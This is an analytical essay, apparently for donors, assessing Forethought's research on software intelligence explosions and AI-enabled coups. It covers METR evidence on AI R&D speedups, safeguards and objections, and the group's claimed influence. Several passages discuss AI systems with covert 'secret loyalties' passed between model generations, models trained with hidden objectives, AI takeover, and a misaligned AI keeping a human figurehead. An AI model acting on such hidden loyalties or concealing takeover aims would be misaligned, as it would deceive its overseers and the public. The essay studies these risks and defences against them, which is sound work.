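In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a colleague used a model with three uncertain inputs to turn the argument into rough odds. They assume that AI capabilities start improving between 2 and 32 times as fast when AI takes over the research, and they give a 60% chance that progress then accelerates. They also assume that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. They ran the model on many random combinations of these inputs.

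| Progress from software alone | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means progress at the recent rate, from chips and software together. Forethought estimates that the most dramatic outcomes are unlikely, but a one in five chance of a decade's progress in a year is still concerning. The percentages depend heavily on Forethought's judgement about the inputs, and someone who thought computing power would be a severe bottleneck could enter different inputs and get a much smaller explosion.

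### AI research by AI in 2026

When these papers came out, full automation of AI research was so distant that they had to rely mostly on historical trends. By late 2026 there was direct evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's original chart, time horizons doubled every four months. The November update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The trend is more reliable than any one model's exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon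 trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

Models did worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training methods may partly explain this. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 also failed at some more technical work, including research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Eth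 and Davidson's argument assumes AI that can do the whole job, including having the ideas, which these models could not do.

Yet AI may speed up research a great deal before it can do all of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), investigators with unusual access to the company estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the investigators would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

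Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power had not sped up. If labour and computing power matter equally for improving software, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

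Her assumption of equal importance would halve the effect of extra AI researchers, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.6–0.95. Progress could then accelerate only if each doubling of software efficiency more than doubled the amount of useful research labour. For the estimate that started at r = 1.2, research labour would have to more than triple.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that a moderate improvement in AI capabilities had produced a surprisingly large increase in research labour. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before. He also thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the compute objection, which holds that faster labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some better algorithms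 may appear only when developers train larger models.

He came to think an intelligence explosion was only moderately more likely, and wrote that it "could go either way". Lifland and colleagues, at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, were more confident. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and that society could not handle even that speed. If METR is right, Anthropic reached a twofold speedup while people were still doing part of the research.

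## The research on AI-enabled coups and its influence

Forethought thinks AI progress could speed up greatly, which would make it very important who controls the systems driving it. In April 2025, a month after its launch, Forethought published *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on the danger that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. The report begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which spreads power through a society. A ruler whose AI could do all their jobs would no longer need their cooperation.

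The report concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use such AI to stage a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy. Much AI safety research deals with systems that pursue their own goals, but in these scenarios the danger comes from a person whose AI does what they want. Davidson considers the risk of such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves, but much more neglected.

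### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

The report describes three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state might insist that military AI systems put the leader's orders above the law, and if those systems had replaced human soldiers, there would be no soldiers left to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about full autonomy, but worry that competition with rivals would rush them. Loyal AI in the civil service could also help a leader watch and censor opponents and gradually dismantle democracy. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little after a takeover, because the new rulers could replace the strikers with AI.

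The second risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the public but covertly serves one person or group. The report treats leaders inside AI projects as the greatest danger here, especially where AI has replaced their staff. If AI systems built their successors, they could pass a hidden loyalty from one generation to the next, until a government or army adopted a system that had it. Researchers have already built models with hidden objectives to show that it can be done. In a note to *Extreme power concentration*, a later article for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes those examples as very basic and easy to detect. But outsiders might struggle to detect a loyalty hidden by a company whose AI was far better than theirs.

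The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Only a few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI, and their leaders could keep the best models to themselves on security grounds. A software intelligence explosion could then put one project far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders would have the equivalent of an enormous expert staff, without employees who might warn the public. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since it would help a leader plan a takeover and hide it from weaker systems.

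Someone staging a coup might need to control only a fraction of a country's forces. Hadshar gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967. Small forces can succeed when other units don't intervene because they are confused, intimidated or unwilling to shed blood.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to audit their models for secret loyalties, stop insiders from tampering with training, monitor what their AI systems do, and be open about what those systems can do. They also want governments to oversee developers. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours lists related measures. Developers could train AI to follow the law and write their contracts with governments so that neither side gains too much influence. If a powerful model is too dangerous to release to everyone, several trusted bodies, such as a legislature and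 independent auditors, could have access to it. The article also lists stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. They reply that no one acting alone could remove safeguards such as government oversight and terms of service built into the technology. Others would be harder to abandon once they were working well and people understood the reasons for them. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they think powerful people have good reason to accept binding rules while none of them can be sure of winning. Some might never consider seizing power unless an obvious opportunity arose.

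A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site where Davidson introduced the report, proposed a stricter safeguard. Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and the reader asked why these should exist if they are the easiest to misuse. Someone replied that the idea was plausible, and that developers could train models that were very useful internally but still refused some requests. They could then make less restricted versions only for particular safety tests and delete them afterwards.

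### Objections to the report

Some readers doubted that preventing coups would make the world safer overall. When he introduced the report, Davidson wrote that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* replied that the same figure could be a reason to prefer a coup. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, then anyone who put the risk of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer a successful coup, provided it ended the race to build AI and that risk with it.

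One answer was that coups would tend to succeed where AI takeover was already unlikely. If AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, they would evidently be following human instructions. For example, AI takeover might have a 30% chance overall but only a 5% chance in the cases where a human coup would work. Preventing those coups would then avoid a 10% loss but incur a 5% expected loss. Another commenter doubted that a successful coup would be such good evidence of obedience, since a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as that was convenient.

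The two sides partly agreed in the end that each safeguard needs checking for its effect on AI takeover. Audits probably reduce the risk of both coups and AI takeover, because they make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. Centralising AI development might reduce the pressure to neglect safety but make a coup easier. Davidson has argued elsewhere that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, so the one-tenth figure was a concession to critics.

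Publicity is another risk. A commenter suggested that a leader who feared an AI-enabled coup might install allies in AI companies or speed up the race with China. 80,000 Hours accepts that the work could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or convincing them that they must act first. Stronger government oversight of companies could also make it easier for officials to seize power. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of a coup in mind for now but not to work on it directly. It considers work on audits and transparency safer than detailed studies of how a takeover might happen.

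The report's weakest point is its treatment of likelihood. On Forethought's Manifund page, a commenter named Serhat wrote in autumn 2026 that the report identified plausible threats, but asked for evidence of their relative likelihood. The report's summary gives no odds for its scenarios, although Forethought has given odds for software intelligence explosions. Past coups are little help in estimating the risk. 80,000 Hours notes that they almost never happen in mature democracies, but they have all depended on human cooperation, which AI might make unnecessary. The historical record is therefore not enough to dismiss the risk, though this doesn't show that the risk is high.

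Serhat also asked how anyone could test whether the safeguards work. One team can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether another team finds it, but finding a crude example would be weak evidence that the team could find one that a far more capable AI had concealed. It is much harder to test in advance whether a legislature would stand up to a president who controlled an automated army.

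Hadshar now thinks a focus on coups may leave out much of the danger. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, reports her view that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup or dramatic end to democracy. If AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, for example, the government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Biased AI advisers could also make it harder for people to notice what was happening and organise against it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a country or company with a small early lead will pull further ahead even when its rivals follow the same growth path. Safeguards against a military takeover would do little to prevent these ways of concentrating power.

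### Checking the influence Forethought claims

Forethought says its research has "already fed into AI companies' plans" and influenced several other organisations. The evidence is strongest for 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded. According to Forethought, 80,000 Hours said the research was one of the main influences on its new ranking of world problems. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* ranks extreme power concentration second, after power-seeking AI systems, and names Forethought and Coefficient Giving among its main sources. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reprinted the ranking, so it has reached at least some readers outside effective altruism.

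In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced that "AI-enabled power grabs" had been added near the top of the list. It described secret loyalties, one of the report's central ideas, but did not mention Forethought. The list already had an entry on "risks of stable totalitarianism" that covered similar risks, so Forethought probably helped to make an existing concern more specific and prominent. 80,000 Hours also warned that the problem might prove less pressing once more people had studied it.

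The ranking is also not fully independent of Forethought. Hadshar, a Forethought researcher and co-author of the coups report, announced in *New 80k problem profile* (2025) that she had written 80,000 Hours' article making the case for working on the problem. Forethought also runs the article's form for readers who want to do so. 80,000 Hours had put power grabs near the top of its list months before that announcement, so her article cannot explain the original decision. But the article does not give donors an independent assessment of Forethought's work.

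The claim about AI companies is harder to check. Forethought says it advises staff at frontier companies on reducing some of the risks it has studied, and its fundraising page mentions advice on model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's AI should behave. It does not name the companies or say which policies changed. The Manifund comments by Perez, of Anthropic, and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suggest that people at both companies value the work, but neither man said his employer had adopted a safeguard because of it.

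Forethought also says that its research led to the creation of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund makes initial investments of $100,000. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston listed products he hoped to fund, such as tools for forecasting and negotiating treaties. These resemble the technologies Forethought wants to speed up, which help people reason and coordinate. But Ralston does not mention Forethought there or in a later essay about the fund's purpose and investments. Forethought may know from private conversations that it inspired him.

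The fund has little to do with coups. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston names investments in insurance standards for AI agents, cybersecurity for small businesses and technology that verifies where an AI model is running. He writes that profit-driven companies are unlikely to solve some dangers, including authoritarian lock-in through surveillance.

Two other claims are weaker evidence of Forethought's influence than they might seem. Forethought says that its researchers contributed to the International AI Safety Report, which has more than 100 authors, but its donation page does not identify the researchers or what they wrote. Contributing to such a large document shows that its organisers valued someone's expertise, but not that Forethought changed the conclusions. Forethought also says that its paper on AI tools informed a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation.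 *AI tools for existential security*, by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, acknowledges that the foundation had supported one of them. A funder that acts on research it helped pay for has found the research useful, but it was already interested in the subject.

### Longview's call for proposals

In 2026 Longview Philanthropy, which had already recommended Forethought to donors, invited others to apply for funding to work on the same problem. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and separate funding for individuals who wanted to move into the field. Applications closed on 2 July. Longview gave no total, but the sums are large for this subject. A single grant of $2 million a year for 18 months would come to $3 million, and as of September 2025 the only public grant round that 80,000 Hours knew of was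 worth $4 million.

Longview's account of the danger closely resembles the coups report.

| Idea | Davidson and colleagues | Longview |
|---|---|---|
| Power without cooperation | AI replaces the soldiers, officials and workers a ruler depends on | "Coalition substitution": automation removes people who could object |
| Loyal AI | Separate risk factors for open and secret loyalty | One mechanism, "singular loyalties", which may be open or secret |
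| Unequal access | A few people control AI that could help them stage a coup | Those in command keep the most advanced AI for themselves |

The call's twelve priority areas also include several of the report's safeguards, such as detecting secret loyalties, improving company policies and overseeing governments' use of AI. The call extends beyond coups to mass surveillance, economies where most people's labour has lost its value, and AI tools that help citizens judge what they are told. Longview also asked for research on building data centres in allied democracies, which MacAskill and Moorhouse had recommended. Other areas include autonomous weapons, AI that follows the law, and ways to notice secret agreements between governments and AI companies.

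Forethought probably had some influence on Longview, which had evaluated the group, but the public evidence can't establish how much its research shaped the call. The text does not name Forethought, and similar ideas were already circulating. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI that companies use internally before release, appeared in the same month as the coups report. It also describes how a small group could replace the conspirators a coup once needed, and it includes a scenario in which an executive misuses privileged access to a company's next model. The field is also so small that its members would probably share a vocabulary. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of research directions posted on LessWrong, work on the problem comes largely from Forethought and two small groups, one of them the writer's own.

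Longview also left open how likely the danger was, acknowledging that it lacked "detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold". It still considered the danger serious enough to act on, because hard-to-reverse steps might come within five years. The call therefore shows that a major funder finds the argument persuasive, but provides no new evidence for it.

### The return on the money

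For donors, the coups report looks like good value by the standards of research. Forethought published it on a modest launch budget, and within about a year a leading careers charity had ranked the problem second in the world and a large funder had opened a grant programme for it. If Forethought was responsible for even a small part of that, it drew more money and talent to the problem than it spent. Dalton had this kind of success in mind when he called the group a high-variance bet.

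Unlike the earlier donors, the later ones were funding a team that planned to spend more than $4 million a year, and they were judging it largely by work it had done when it was smaller. Much of the new work is also less suited to a single striking paper. Stefan Torges, Forethought's head of strategic initiatives, develops policy proposals and technical plans for audits, and tries to find people who can carry them out. A company or government that adopts one of these safeguards may not say where the idea came from. The group also planned to hand its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to pursue it.

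Forethought also widened its research plans for 2026 to include AI character, such as how AI systems should respond when someone asks for help gaining power, and striking deals with AI systems, which might make misaligned ones less likely to attempt a takeover. It began exploring space governance with the philosopher Toby Ord, and in 2026 released a podcast episode on whether the first country to industrialise the solar system would gain a lasting advantage.

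Serhat's broader complaint on Manifund was that Forethought measures success by publications, podcast views and influence within one research community, which do not show that any real danger has fallen. Most of Forethought's evidence is of this kind, such as more than 20 papers in its first year and 140,000 YouTube views for MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours. Serhat asked for verifiable outcomes, and for findings that would change the group's mind, but had received no reply on the page by 1 December 2026.

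The application on the same page lists likely causes of failure, including poor choices of research topic, good ideas that nobody acts on, and AI that arrives too soon for the work to matter. These are sensible worries, but Forethought doesn't say how it would recognise most of them. It could have partly answered Serhat. Although no one can observe a coup that a safeguard prevented, anyone can check whether a company has published rules against helping with power grabs or let outsiders audit its models for secret loyalties. Some findings would also count against the agenda. The report's case about secret loyalty and exclusive access would be much weaker if auditors reliably caught well-hidden loyalties and competing companies stayed close in ability.
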